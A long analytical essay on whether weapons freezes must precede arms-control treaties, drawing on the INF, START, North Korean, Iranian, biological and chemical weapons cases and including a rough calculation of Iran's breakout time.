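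The United States was still adding cruise missiles in Europe in 1987, so there was no mutual freeze. If both sides had accepted the original Soviet offer, the SS-20s would have stayed in service at least until a later agreement, and the United States would have had no missiles of its own to trade for them. This strongly supports the critics' view of Europe, but it does not show that a freeze would have ruled out the later treaty, since Gorbachev had other reasons to want a treaty.

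The treaty supported the freeze campaign's position on verification. It let inspectors visit missile bases, storage sites and repair plants, and watch the gates of one assembly plant in each country around the clock. Critics in 1982 had doubted that the Soviet Union would ever accept such access. The ban was also total, as Forsberg had wanted for all nuclear missiles, so once the existing missiles were gone, even one new one would have been a violation.

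The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. Gottemoeller writes in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* that the United States learned after 2010 that Russia was developing a banned cruise missile. As a State Department official, she raised the matter with Russian officials more than 20 times, and they never acknowledged that the missile existed. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Destroying the old missiles had protected both sides for years, but a country that could still build other missiles could eventually build the banned kind again.

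### START and the SALT II ceilings

START took nine years to negotiate, including a break of more than a year after the Soviet walkout. Reagan first proposed cutting ballistic missile warheads by about a third, to 5,000 on each side, with the deepest cuts in the large land-based missiles the Soviet Union relied on. In *The Limits of Arm Control*, Asman (1983) called this proposal the first real effort to slash nuclear arsenals since strategic talks began in 1969 and blamed the Soviet Union for rejecting it, but others in Washington thought the proposal was one-sided.

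Both countries kept modernising their forces. American defence spending rose by 34% between 1981 and 1986, from $317 billion to $426 billion. The United States revived the B-1 bomber, began producing the MX and developed the Trident II, all of which the freeze would have stopped. In July 1991 the two sides nevertheless signed a treaty that limited each to 6,000 warheads, under its counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. It also halved the number of warheads on the largest Soviet missiles. Gottemoeller, who worked on the treaty, says it brought each side down from about 12,000 deployed warheads.

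Some restraints did apply during the negotiations, however, because both governments had promised to respect the SALT II limits. Some conservatives disliked even this, and in a letter held by the Reagan Library they objected to a Senate committee resolution that would have written the American promise into law. In 1985, when a new Trident submarine would have taken the United States over one of the SALT II ceilings, Reagan had an older missile submarine dismantled.

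Asman thought the Soviet Union was cheating, notably by testing two new types of ICBM when SALT II allowed one. He also doubted that the limits mattered much, as did some supporters of arms control. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American Joint Chiefs had expected SALT II to have only a "nominal" effect on their own plans, and the Soviet Union could have roughly doubled its warheads without breaking the treaty.

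In November 1986 the United States deliberately exceeded the SALT II limits by equipping one more bomber with cruise missiles. By then the START talks were beginning to make progress, and they continued after the limits had lapsed. The limits may have helped in the early years by making the other side's forces more predictable. But they were ceilings that left room for modernisation, and they did not cover INF missiles, so they do not support the claim that a freeze must come first.

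The order of events matched neither resolution in Congress. The INF Treaty both reduced the missiles it covered to zero and permanently banned their production. START reduced weapons to equal levels, as Jackson and Warner wanted, but the two countries did not then freeze the weapons that remained.

### Did the build-up produce the treaties?

The weapons that a freeze would have stopped may even have been necessary for an agreement. Gottemoeller writes that "sometimes the weapons have to be built before they can be reduced" and gives the INF missiles as the main example. She argues that once the Pershing II and cruise missiles were in Europe, Soviet command posts in Moscow could be attacked without warning. This gave Soviet leaders a reason to give up the SS-20s, which posed a similar threat to European capitals.

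Woolf objects that people usually reach this conclusion by starting from a successful treaty, looking back for earlier spending on weapons, and assuming that the spending caused it. A country that feels threatened can also build more weapons, as the Soviet Union often did. In 1983 it reacted to the American missiles by leaving the talks, and Woolf thinks the deployment would not have led to a treaty without a change of leadership. NATO also did not want the missiles only as a bargaining chip, since it said in 1979 that it needed to modernise its forces even if the Soviet Union limited the SS-20.

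She makes a similar case about START. The talks made no progress while American budgets were rising, and began to move only after spending had levelled off. In the last years of the talks, the new American weapons slowed the negotiators, who had to work out limits and counting rules for each one. That supports one of the freeze campaign's arguments, that it is easier to stop new weapons than to fit them into a treaty later.

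The MX is a weak example of a bargaining chip. In 1983 a presidential commission recommended deploying it, partly because it could win cuts in large Soviet missiles. Woolf finds no evidence that the Reagan administration planned to give it up, and START did not restrict it. Halperin warned in 1983 that weapons justified to Congress as bargaining chips usually turn out to be non-negotiable abroad. The United States did agree to scrap the MX in START II, signed in January 1993, when Russia was short of money and accepted a ban on land-based missiles with several warheads. But that treaty never entered into force, and Russia withdrew in 2002 and kept its large missiles. Woolf takes this as a warning about terms a country accepts out of weakness.

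Woolf is also sceptical about the bargaining value of Safeguard, the missile-defence system that the United States traded for limits in 1972. Soviet leaders probably knew that it had barely survived in the Senate, and they may have wanted limits because of their own costs. Woolf concedes that nobody can know how the talks would have gone without Safeguard. Halperin thought the close vote itself gave both sides a reason to negotiate, because the Soviet Union had to fear that Congress would fund the system and Nixon had to fear that it would not. If he was right, a programme whose funding is in doubt may be a better bargaining chip than one that is certain to go ahead.

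Woolf considers Gorbachev the most important factor, who wanted to reform the Soviet economy and reduce its military burden, and was willing to propose very deep cuts. His arrival is only part of the explanation, because the Soviet government had agreed to resume talks in January 1985, two months before he took office, while American missiles were still arriving. The missiles gave the United States something to trade, but the deal also needed a Soviet leader willing to accept it. Gorbachev's predecessors had rejected the zero option under the same military pressure.

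Public pressure had its greatest effect on whether the talks took place. In 1981 Reagan's secretary of state, Alexander Haig, wanted early negotiations partly because of anti-nuclear feeling in West Germany and elsewhere, according to the History News Network. That May, Reagan committed himself to both parts of NATO's decision, deploying new missiles in Europe and negotiating limits on them. Protests may also have encouraged the Soviet Union to hold out in the hope that European governments would cancel the missiles without any Soviet concession.

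Wittner goes further and credits the freeze campaign and other anti-nuclear groups with much of what followed. In April 1982, soon after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, Reagan began saying that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983, as protests spread, he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev met leaders of the freeze campaign and said that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. Wittner counts Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests among the results.

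This is good evidence that the movement influenced both men, but Wittner overstates the result when he writes that by the early 1990s the two countries had stopped developing and deploying nuclear weapons. START allowed new missiles within its limits, and the US Navy continued to arm its submarines with the Trident II, which Forsberg had wanted to stop in 1980.

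## North Korea and Iran: temporary freezes under inspection

In the Cold War talks, both sides had weapons to freeze. North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2013 were negotiating over programmes that might lead to a bomb, and the United States and its partners offered fuel and sanctions relief rather than limits on their own weapons. In both cases, the parties agreed to an inspected freeze as the first step towards a larger settlement. North Korea's freeze lasted eight years before collapsing, while Iran's lasted about two years, until a full agreement replaced it.

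A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. North Korea produced plutonium in reactor fuel and separated it out chemically at a reprocessing plant. Iran used centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5%, and bomb material contains about 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, monitored both countries' freezes.

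### What North Korea stopped

In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon. The rods held enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs. In June the former American president Jimmy Carter visited the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, who agreed not to refuel the reactor or reprocess the rods while his government and the United States talked. Washington had made this a condition for a third round of talks, which opened on 8 July, according to GlobalSecurity's *1994 Agreed Framework*.

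The North Korean freeze is one of the few that came before a round of talks, though it was a condition for continuing the talks rather than starting them. The United States and North Korea had already held two rounds in 1993 with the reactor running.

The Agreed Framework, signed on 21 October 1994, turned this promise into a broader freeze. It covered the small reactor, two much larger ones under construction, and the related plants. North Korea had to seal its reprocessing facilities and cease activities there, as NTI, an American nuclear-security organisation, summarises the terms. The full text, in the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), set out this order:

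| When | North Korea | United States and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month | Freezes the reactors and related plants | Have already given written assurances |
| Within three months | Keeps the freeze | Begin oil deliveries, rising to 500,000 tons a year |
| When much of the replacement reactor project is complete | Accounts to the IAEA for all its nuclear material | Deliver the key nuclear parts afterwards |
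| When the project is complete (target 2003) | Finishes dismantling the frozen reactors and plants | Have supplied about 2,000 megawatts of new capacity |

The new reactors would be less suited to making bomb material, and the oil would replace the energy North Korea lost in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* points out that the inspections to account for all of North Korea's nuclear material came between the freeze and the dismantling. The United States therefore accepted years of uncertainty about how much plutonium North Korea had separated before 1994, in return for an immediate halt to making more.

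### What inspectors could and could not see

IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon throughout the freeze. Seals and cameras showed whether anyone had entered the reprocessing plant, and American technicians helped pack the spent fuel into canisters that inspectors could check. A running reactor also gives off heat that satellites can detect, so a restart would have been hard to hide.

The monitored freeze did not cover uranium enrichment. The Framework committed North Korea to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea, which banned enrichment, but it gave the inspectors no way to look for hidden centrifuges. A centrifuge plant can fit inside an ordinary industrial building and gives off little that anyone can detect from a distance.

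In October 2002 an American envoy, James Kelly, told North Korean officials that the United States knew about a secret enrichment programme. His delegation said the officials admitted it, although North Korea later denied this. In November the United States and its partners suspended the oil deliveries. On 12 December North Korea announced that it was ending the freeze. It then removed the seals and cameras, and expelled the inspectors at the end of the month. The replacement reactors, due in 2003, were years behind schedule.

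| Step after the freeze | Date | Time since 12 December 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor restarts | Late February 2003 | About 2½ months |
| North Korea says it has reprocessed all 8,000 rods | End of June 2003 | About 6½ months |
| First nuclear test | 9 October 2006 | 3 years and 10 months |

How long rebuilding takes depends on which level matters to a rival. If that level is enough plutonium for several bombs, North Korea needed about half a year. It did not have to wait for the restarted reactor, because the fuel rods from 1994 were still in a storage pond next to it eight years later. The Framework had provided for their safe storage and eventual disposal, but they never left the country in that time. American visitors found the pond empty in January 2004.

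The two larger reactors deteriorated while construction was stopped, and North Korea never finished them. They could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, so stopping their construction had a lasting benefit, even though the halt at the small reactor was easy to reverse.

Critics say that the United States gave North Korea aid to stop producing plutonium while it secretly pursued uranium enrichment. Defenders reply that in 2002 the plutonium was much closer to use in a weapon than the uranium, and that by stopping the oil shipments the United States lost the freeze on the more urgent danger. The defenders have the better case on timing. American officials concluded that the 2006 test used plutonium, and North Korea did not show outsiders a working centrifuge plant until 2010. But a government that discovers a secret programme can hardly keep providing aid as if nothing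 had happened. The Framework had no agreed procedure for handling a violation outside the frozen sites, so the dispute over uranium ended the whole arrangement.

### When Iran had to stop first

Before 2013, other governments twice asked Iran to halt enrichment first and negotiate afterwards. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment in October 2003 and extended the suspension in November 2004 while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany. The talks produced no lasting settlement. Iran resumed some of the halted work in August 2005 and enrichment itself in early 2006.

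In May 2006 the United States offered to join the European talks if Iran first fully suspended enrichment again. Iran, which then had one working group of 164 centrifuges, refused. By the time the United States dropped the condition in 2009, Iran had installed several thousand, and by late 2013 it had about 19,000. The demand for a full freeze before talks therefore helped delay serious negotiation while the programme grew. Iran might have expanded the programme anyway, but the condition did not give the United States a way to stop it.

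### The interim deal of November 2013

On 24 November 2013 Iran and six powers (Britain, France, Germany, China, Russia and the United States) agreed to an interim deal, the *Joint Plan of Action* (E3+3 and Iran, 2013). Iran was still enriching uranium during the talks, so no freeze was in force before it agreed to this one. The freeze began in January 2014 for a renewable six-month term.

| Subject | What Iran agreed to |
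|---|---|
| Enrichment level | Nothing above 5%, where it had been reaching 20% |
| Stock of 20% uranium | Keep half as oxide for research-reactor fuel and dilute the rest to 5% or less |
| New uranium at up to 5% | Convert it to oxide once a new plant was ready |
| Natanz, the main enrichment plant | Add no centrifuges and leave idle ones idle |
| Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | Run only the 4 groups of centrifuges already working, out of 16 |
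| Arak, an unfinished reactor that could have made plutonium | Install no more components and bring in no fuel or heavy water |
| Centrifuge production | Build only replacements for damaged machines |
| Research | Continue existing work, without accumulating enriched uranium |

Centrifuges enrich uranium as a gas, so uranium oxide cannot be enriched further until a plant converts it back to gas. Iran promised not to build a line for this conversion. It also diluted part of its stock, a small reduction that went slightly beyond a freeze.

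Inspectors could visit Natanz and Fordow every day to check surveillance records. They also gained access to the workshops that made and assembled centrifuges, and to uranium mines and mills. This access partly addressed the problem that had arisen in North Korea, because a secret plant needs both centrifuges and uranium, and these are harder to divert if inspectors can track them from the start.

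In return, the six powers paused efforts to cut Iran's oil sales further and promised no new nuclear sanctions from the UN or the European Union. The US administration also promised not to impose any, though it could not bind Congress. The six powers released some of Iran's oil money held abroad and suspended sanctions on petrochemicals, gold and the car industry. The White House valued the relief at about $7 billion over six months. Most of the sanctions on oil and banking stayed in place, so Iran still had a strong reason to seek a final agreement.

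The parties aimed to finish that agreement and begin carrying it out within a year, but they took nearly 20 months to agree and 26 to begin. They extended the interim deal several times, and the IAEA's monthly reports generally found that Iran was complying. However, in late 2014 Iran fed uranium gas into a newer type of centrifuge, and stopped when the United States objected. Its oxide plant also ran late, so the stock of low-enriched gas sometimes grew.

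The final agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, followed on 14 July 2015. In it, the E3/EU+3 and Iran stated that it built on how they had carried out the interim deal. It capped enrichment at 3.67% and the enriched stock at 300 kg of uranium gas. Iran could enrich with up to 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. The centrifuge limits were to last about ten years and the stock limit fifteen.

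### How breakout time works

*Nuclear breakout time* is the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it openly abandoned its limits. It doesn't include building the bomb itself, which takes longer. American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the 2015 agreement and at least a year under it. Some people now want to adapt the measure to AI.

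A simple version of the calculation divides the work needed by the rate at which the centrifuges can do it:

T = W / (N × s)

Here *T* is the time in years and *W* is the total work needed, measured in *separative work units*. *N* is the number of centrifuges, and *s* is the work each does in a year, about 0.8 units for Iran's oldest type. *W* depends heavily on how enriched the starting material is, because most of the work goes into the early stages, when nearly all the uranium is the unwanted isotope. By the IAEA's rule of thumb, one bomb needs about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%.

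| Starting material | Approximate work still needed for one bomb (units) |
|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 5,400 |
| 3.5% | 1,300 |
| 20% | 290 |
| 60% | 60 |

These figures assume efficient plants and typical losses. In 2013 Iran had several tonnes of low-enriched uranium, far more than one bomb needed, and was running just under 10,000 centrifuges. If 10,000 machines did 8,000 units of work a year, they would take about two months to do 1,300 units.

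Under the 2015 agreement, Iran's 5,060 machines could do about 4,050 units a year. The 300 kg of gas would provide only a quarter of the material for a bomb, and Iran would have to enrich the rest from natural uranium. The total work rises to about 4,400 units, which would take 13 months. Both limits were necessary for this result:

| | 10,000 centrifuges | 5,060 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Large stock of 3.5% uranium | 2 months | 4 months |
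| 300 kg of gas at 3.67% | 6½ months | 13 months |

The rough calculation gives a result close to the official estimates, which came from more detailed models. It also shows why the interim deal addressed the 20% uranium first. That material had already undergone most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade, so removing it lengthened breakout time before anyone had dismantled a centrifuge.

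Breakout time is also the longest that other states could have to respond. If inspectors were at the plants every day, those states would learn of a breakout almost at once and have most of the year to respond, but without inspectors much of that time could pass before they noticed. The estimate also assumes that the state uses its known plants, so it does not cover a breakout at a hidden one.

### After the American withdrawal

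President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. The IAEA had been reporting that Iran was keeping the limits, and Iran kept them for another year. It then broke them in stages:

- July 2019: it exceeded the limits on its stock and on enrichment level.
- January 2021: it returned to 20%.
- April 2021: it reached 60%.
- May 2022: it had about 43 kg at 60%, roughly enough for one bomb if enriched further.

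In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official put Iran's breakout time at about 12 days. Three years and seven months earlier, it had been a year.

Part of the reason is that the agreement had not destroyed Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. Iran sent most of its enriched uranium abroad, but it stored about 13,000 centrifuges, and its engineers kept working on better models. It could rebuild its stock with newer machines that enriched uranium several times as fast as the old ones. Iran also cut back inspections from 2021, so other governments could see less as the remaining time grew shorter.

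By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said this could be enough for up to ten bombs, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade*. By the calculation above, even the 5,060 old centrifuges would need less than a week to make enough weapons-grade uranium for the first bomb.

That month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, as The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports, but nobody outside Iran could establish what had happened to the uranium. The UN restored its sanctions on Iran in September 2025. In October Iran declared the 2015 agreement over, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as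 instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026).

### A freeze without inspectors in 2026

A second war began on 28 February 2026, and in June the two governments tried a freeze again. Geo News' *Text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding released by US* (2026) contains their memorandum, which American officials read out to reporters. Iran would keep its nuclear programme at its "current status quo" while the two sides negotiated a final deal within 60 days, and the United States would impose no new sanctions and send no more forces to the region. The United States would also lift its naval blockade and immediately allow Iran to export oil.

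This exchange resembles the one in 2013, but the freeze was much vaguer. In 2013 inspectors knew how many centrifuges were running, and the interim deal named the plants and the work permitted at each. In June 2026 nobody outside Iran could say what the status quo was. The memorandum promised a body to monitor compliance but did not describe it. The IAEA was to supervise the dilution of Iran's enriched uranium under a mechanism the two sides had yet to agree on. A week later Grossi said that inspections would happen, according to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026).

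The inspections did not take place at the bombed sites. Fighting resumed in early July over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and both sides accused each other of breaking the memorandum. Iran then suspended its commitments, as Daily Pakistan's *Iran officially suspends Islamabad MoU, escalating attacks in Gulf* reports.

An opinion article on the Greek news site Newsbeast blames the collapse on the order of steps, because the United States began lifting pressure at once while the checks on Iran came later. This is a fair criticism of the design, but it probably does not explain the collapse. The two sides returned to war over ships, and no one had shown that Iran broke the nuclear freeze, although no one could have shown that it was complying either.

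By 13 November inspectors still could not locate the 440.9 kg, or another 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Grossi has urged Iran to readmit inspectors gradually, partly because this might make a wider agreement easier. Iran has refused regular monitoring while the United States threatens further attacks. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for strikes, and says a $20 million American reward for nuclear information could tempt inspectors to spy.

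Coe and Vaynman describe this problem, in which the access that reassures one side may help it attack the other. Iran may also have something to hide, but its fear of attack is hard to dismiss because the 2025 bombing began on the day inspectors were due to visit a newly declared plant at Isfahan.

Indirect talks between the United States and Iran were deadlocked by 21 November, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. The United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment. Iran was willing to discuss the stockpile but would not send it abroad.

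### Why a freeze could come first

The 2013 freeze probably helped the talks. Without it, Iran could have kept adding centrifuges during the negotiations, and Congress would have been under pressure to add sanctions. Each government's position would have become harder to defend at home. The freeze removed this pressure for long enough that the talks could continue even after the negotiators missed their deadline several times.

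The freeze may not have been the main reason for the agreement, however. Sanctions had badly damaged Iran's economy, and in 2013 Iranians elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to ease them. In the interim deal, the six powers also accepted that a final agreement would let Iran keep some enrichment. Iran had refused to halt enrichment in 2006, when it had no such assurance.

Each bargain was also easier than one between equal rivals because the two sides traded different things. Iran and North Korea limited nuclear work, and the other side supplied oil or eased sanctions. They did not have to agree on a ratio of forces, as negotiators over battleships and missiles had struggled to do. Iran had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its negotiators could accept limits without asking the United States to match them. Sanctions relief was about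 as easy to reverse as the freeze, since governments could restore sanctions if Iran restarted its centrifuges.

Under the interim deal with Iran, inspectors visited Natanz every day, but the United States did not have to open its own laboratories to inspection. In a freeze between two equal rivals, each would have to halt a programme and let the other check that it had.

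## Biological and chemical weapons: halts with and without inspection

The freezes in North Korea and Iran relied on inspectors, but in 1969 the United States stopped making biological and chemical weapons without asking other countries to verify the halt or to do the same. Within three years it had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, while the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme. A treaty banning chemical weapons was not signed until 1993. By then the United States had restarted chemical weapons production and stopped again, and both countries had accepted inspections.

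### Nixon's renunciation

Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or toxins (poisons that living things make) to harm people, animals or crops. In 1969 Melvin Laird, the American defence secretary, asked for a review of the biological and chemical programmes. Nixon said in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) that nobody had done such a review in over 15 years.

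On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons entirely, dispose of its stocks and limit future work to defences such as vaccines. It would keep its chemical weapons, which use manufactured poisons such as nerve gas, and renounce only their first use. In February 1970 he extended the biological ban to toxins.

The review had found that biological weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage, and Nixon called their consequences "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable". *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests that planners may also have feared that poorer countries would acquire them as a cheap answer to nuclear weapons. On this account, Nixon wanted to persuade those countries that the weapons were useless, although secret American trials had suggested otherwise. His government was also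 being criticized for using herbicides in Vietnam. The Office of the Historian adds that the announcement was meant to prepare the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their possession.

None of these reasons depended on Soviet behaviour. The halt also went further than a freeze. According to 2013 slides by the historian Milton Leitenberg for the University of Maryland, the United States had destroyed its stocks by mid-1971 and then converted its main laboratory and production plant to other work. It invited senior Soviet officials to visit, but they were dismissive.

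### From renunciation to treaty

Britain had already quietly abandoned its own biological weapons when it proposed a separate treaty on them in July 1969. This was four months before Nixon's announcement, so the US renunciation did not start the negotiations. The United States had opposed such a treaty in 1967 and 1968, but Nixon's formal decision, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), reversed that position. According to the summary in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, the decision associated the United States with the British draft.

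The Soviet Union at first opposed a separate treaty but changed its position in 1971. The two superpowers then negotiated the final text and removed the British draft's ban on research and its verification provisions. They signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it entered into force in March 1975. Its parties promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents "of types and in quantities" that had no peaceful justification.

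The renunciation clearly made a ban easier for the United States to accept. A government that has already destroyed its weapons gives up nothing more by signing a ban, even one it cannot verify. There is much less evidence that the American example changed Soviet minds. Leitenberg suggests that the Soviets may instead have seen the end of the American programme as a chance to gain a one-sided advantage.

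### The Soviet programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme dated from 1928. In 1971 four prominent scientists proposed to the Communist Party's Central Committee that the programme use new genetic techniques. Leitenberg, who wrote a 2012 book with Raymond Zilinskas, thinks the scientists mainly wanted money for molecular biology. Drawing on that book, the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that the programme's expansion began at about the time the Soviet Union signed the treaty.

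The programme eventually included five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Many belonged to Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. It employed several thousand scientists and technicians (Wright 2001, *Vladimir Pasechnik*), and about 15% of the work at its institutes was civilian, which helped make the cover believable.

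Officials also hid the purpose of the work from many employees. An institute's public cover story was that it did civilian research, and a second, secret one was that it developed defences against germ warfare. Only people with the highest clearance officially knew about the weapons, and at one institute 30 of the 4,200 employees had that clearance. A senior insider later said that any adult would have understood what the work was for.

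Scientists at the Soviet military institutes knew about the treaty, but their superiors told them that the United States was breaking it. A US deception campaign that ran from the late 1960s until mid-1971 had helped make this believable by falsely implying that the country had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake". But Leitenberg found no mention of it in the available records of the Soviet leadership, so it may have had little influence on the decision to expand the Soviet programme.

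### How the breach came to light

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 64 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, probably after escaping from a weapons laboratory. The Carter and Reagan administrations complained six or seven times. Soviet diplomats replied that such complaints were harming the Biological Weapons Convention, which gave no country the right to inspect the site.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. He revealed a programme ten times as large as British and American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. When the two governments protested privately in May 1990, Gorbachev said he would find out, and later denied having such weapons. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation and banned the programme by decree. A second senior official, Ken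 Alibek, defected that autumn.

The United States, Britain and Russia agreed in September 1992 to visit one another's sites. The visits ended after Russian negotiators insisted on settling detailed rules first and asked for access to American military medical laboratories overseas. Outsiders have still not seen inside the most important military facilities, and the Russian government now denies that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme.

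The prospect of inspection may have had some effect before any inspectors arrived. In November 1986 the Politburo discussed destroying the biological stockpiles and the equipment for filling weapons, because it expected a future chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign visitors. The military and Biopreparat delayed the destruction until about 1990, and advanced research continued. Still, the prospect of inspections under a future treaty led the Politburo to act against the stockpiles, when the treaty the Soviet Union signed in 1972 had not.

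### Why laboratories are hard to check

A laboratory that develops a vaccine may need to grow the same organism as one that develops a weapon, often in similar equipment. The difference can lie in the purpose of the work, the quantity, or what happens to the product afterwards. None of this shows in a satellite photograph, and a visitor who sees the equipment may still not learn what it is for. (AI research that needs little visible equipment raises a similar difficulty.)

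A freeze on biological weapons is as hard to verify as a ban. Biological agents multiply, so a state can maintain a programme without a large stockpile, and the Soviet Union had reserve factories that it could switch to weapons production in wartime. Even if production appeared to have stopped, rivals could not count on much warning before it resumed. Inspectors with wide access might have noticed that the Soviet institutes were too large for their supposed purpose, but such access can also expose commercial and military secrets.

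Diplomats later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Experts had identified 21 possible verification measures by 1993, and formal negotiations on a verification protocol began in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, ending the negotiations.

The American halt helped bring about a treaty but did not restrain the Soviet Union. It probably did not cause the Soviet violation, since the Soviet programme was already more than 40 years old. But neither the halt nor the treaty gave the United States a way to learn whether the Soviet Union had stopped, and Soviet officials could sign without changing their plans. The case counts against the strict claim that a freeze must come first, because only one superpower had stopped when both signed. However, it is poor evidence that rivals can do without a freeze, since the treaty failed to restrain the side that had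 not stopped.

### A production halt with a full stockpile

The American halt in chemical weapons production lasted from 1969 to 1987. Unlike the biological halt, it was a freeze in the ordinary sense, because the United States kept its stockpile. In 1974 the staff of the National Security Council counted 22,400 tons of chemical agent in that stockpile. The Joint Chiefs had earlier estimated that they needed 18,000 to 20,000 tons. About half of the agent was in storage containers rather than shells or bombs, so the military could not have used all of it quickly, but most of it would last for decades.

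The Army wanted to replace part of this stock with *binary weapons*, which carry two relatively safe chemicals that combine into nerve agent on the way to the target. These weapons would be easier to store and move. In August 1974 the House of Representatives voted 218 to 186 against spending $5.8 million on a production plant.

The Joint Chiefs wanted to build binary weapons, while the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency preferred to seek a production ban. The staff paper accepted that no ban could be reliably verified in the Soviet Union. But it pointed out that Congress was already restraining the American programme and would probably continue to, and that a treaty might at least put some legal and political pressure on the Soviet one.

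Before negotiating seriously, the United States wanted to work out how to verify a ban through inspection, but it did not require a freeze. The Soviet Union proposed that each side rely mainly on its own means of checking. The United States halted production for eighteen years, but this did not settle the disagreement.

### Binary weapons and the accord of 1990

Bilateral talks on chemical weapons began in 1976 and broke off in 1980. In April 1984 Vice President George Bush presented a draft treaty with on-site inspections, and the talks resumed that summer. Meanwhile, the Reagan administration was asking Congress for binary weapons, which Congress had refused for three years, according to the Los Angeles Times article *New Chemical Weapons Urged by Reagan Panel* (1985). Congress gave conditional approval that year. In November it also ordered the destruction of the older American stockpile,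 according to Tucker's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*.

Several events then came close together:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1987 | The Soviet Union declares a halt to its own production |
| August 1987 | It accepts inspections on demand, with no right of refusal |
| October 1987 | Foreign experts visit a secret Soviet chemical weapons site |
| December 1987 | The United States starts making binary weapons; the Soviet Union declares that it has no more than 50,000 tons of agent |
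| September 1989 | The two governments agree to exchange data and visits |

On 1 June 1990 Bush, by then president, and Gorbachev signed an accord to cut each stockpile to 5,000 tons by the end of 2002 and to stop production once the accord took effect. American factories were still producing binary shells at the time, so the two sides again agreed on reductions without a mutual freeze.

Inspectors would watch the destruction but could not confirm how much each side had to begin with. The Pentagon estimated the Soviet stockpile at 75,000 tons, while Soviet officials reportedly told the Americans it was about 40,000, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Accord Reducing Chemical Arms to Be Signed Today* (1990). If the Pentagon was right, the Soviet Union could have hidden far more than the 5,000 tons it was allowed to keep. The accord never took effect, but the negotiators of the global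 treaty could build on its terms.

### Did the halt or the new production help more?

Reagan (1985) told Congress that producing binary weapons would be "an essential assist" to the negotiations. The Association of the United States Army agreed in *The Moral High Ground of Chemical Weapons Has Been a Loser*, arguing that the long American halt had been counterproductive because the Soviet Union had little reason to give up a large lead. The Heritage Foundation's *Deterring Chemical War* had claimed in 1983 that the Soviet Union responded to the halt with an unprecedented build-up.

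The evidence for that build-up was thin. The National Security Council staff had admitted in 1974 that they did not know the size or location of Soviet stocks. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *Chemical Warfare* (1983) that most arguments about chemical warfare lacked empirical evidence, and called for better information on what the Soviet Union could do.

The talks survived new production, though opponents had thought it would wreck them. In October 1987 the commander of Soviet chemical forces said new production could "torpedo" the talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets See New U.S. Chemical Arms as Threat*, but the superpowers reached an accord within three years. The Christian Science Monitor's opinion article *Laying Down the Chemical-Arms Sword* credited American leadership on the issue partly to Congress's resistance to binary weapons.

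The timing gives some support to Reagan. The Soviet Union accepted inspections after Congress had approved binary weapons and before the factories started making them, so the prospect of production may have helped persuade it. But Gorbachev was making similar concessions on missiles at the time, and Iraq's use of poison gas against Iran had given both superpowers a reason to stop chemical weapons from spreading.

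The terms of the 1990 accord suggest that the new weapons had limited bargaining value. Charles Flowerree, a former American negotiator, told the Los Angeles Times that the United States agreed to stop production in return for Soviet acceptance that each side could keep about 500 tons until other countries joined a global ban. In May 1991 Bush gave up this reserve and promised to destroy the whole stockpile. The United States had therefore traded its production for a reserve it no longer wanted a year later. The earlier halt saved money and kept the United States from making more nerve gas, but it did not bring an agreement.

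### The Chemical Weapons Convention

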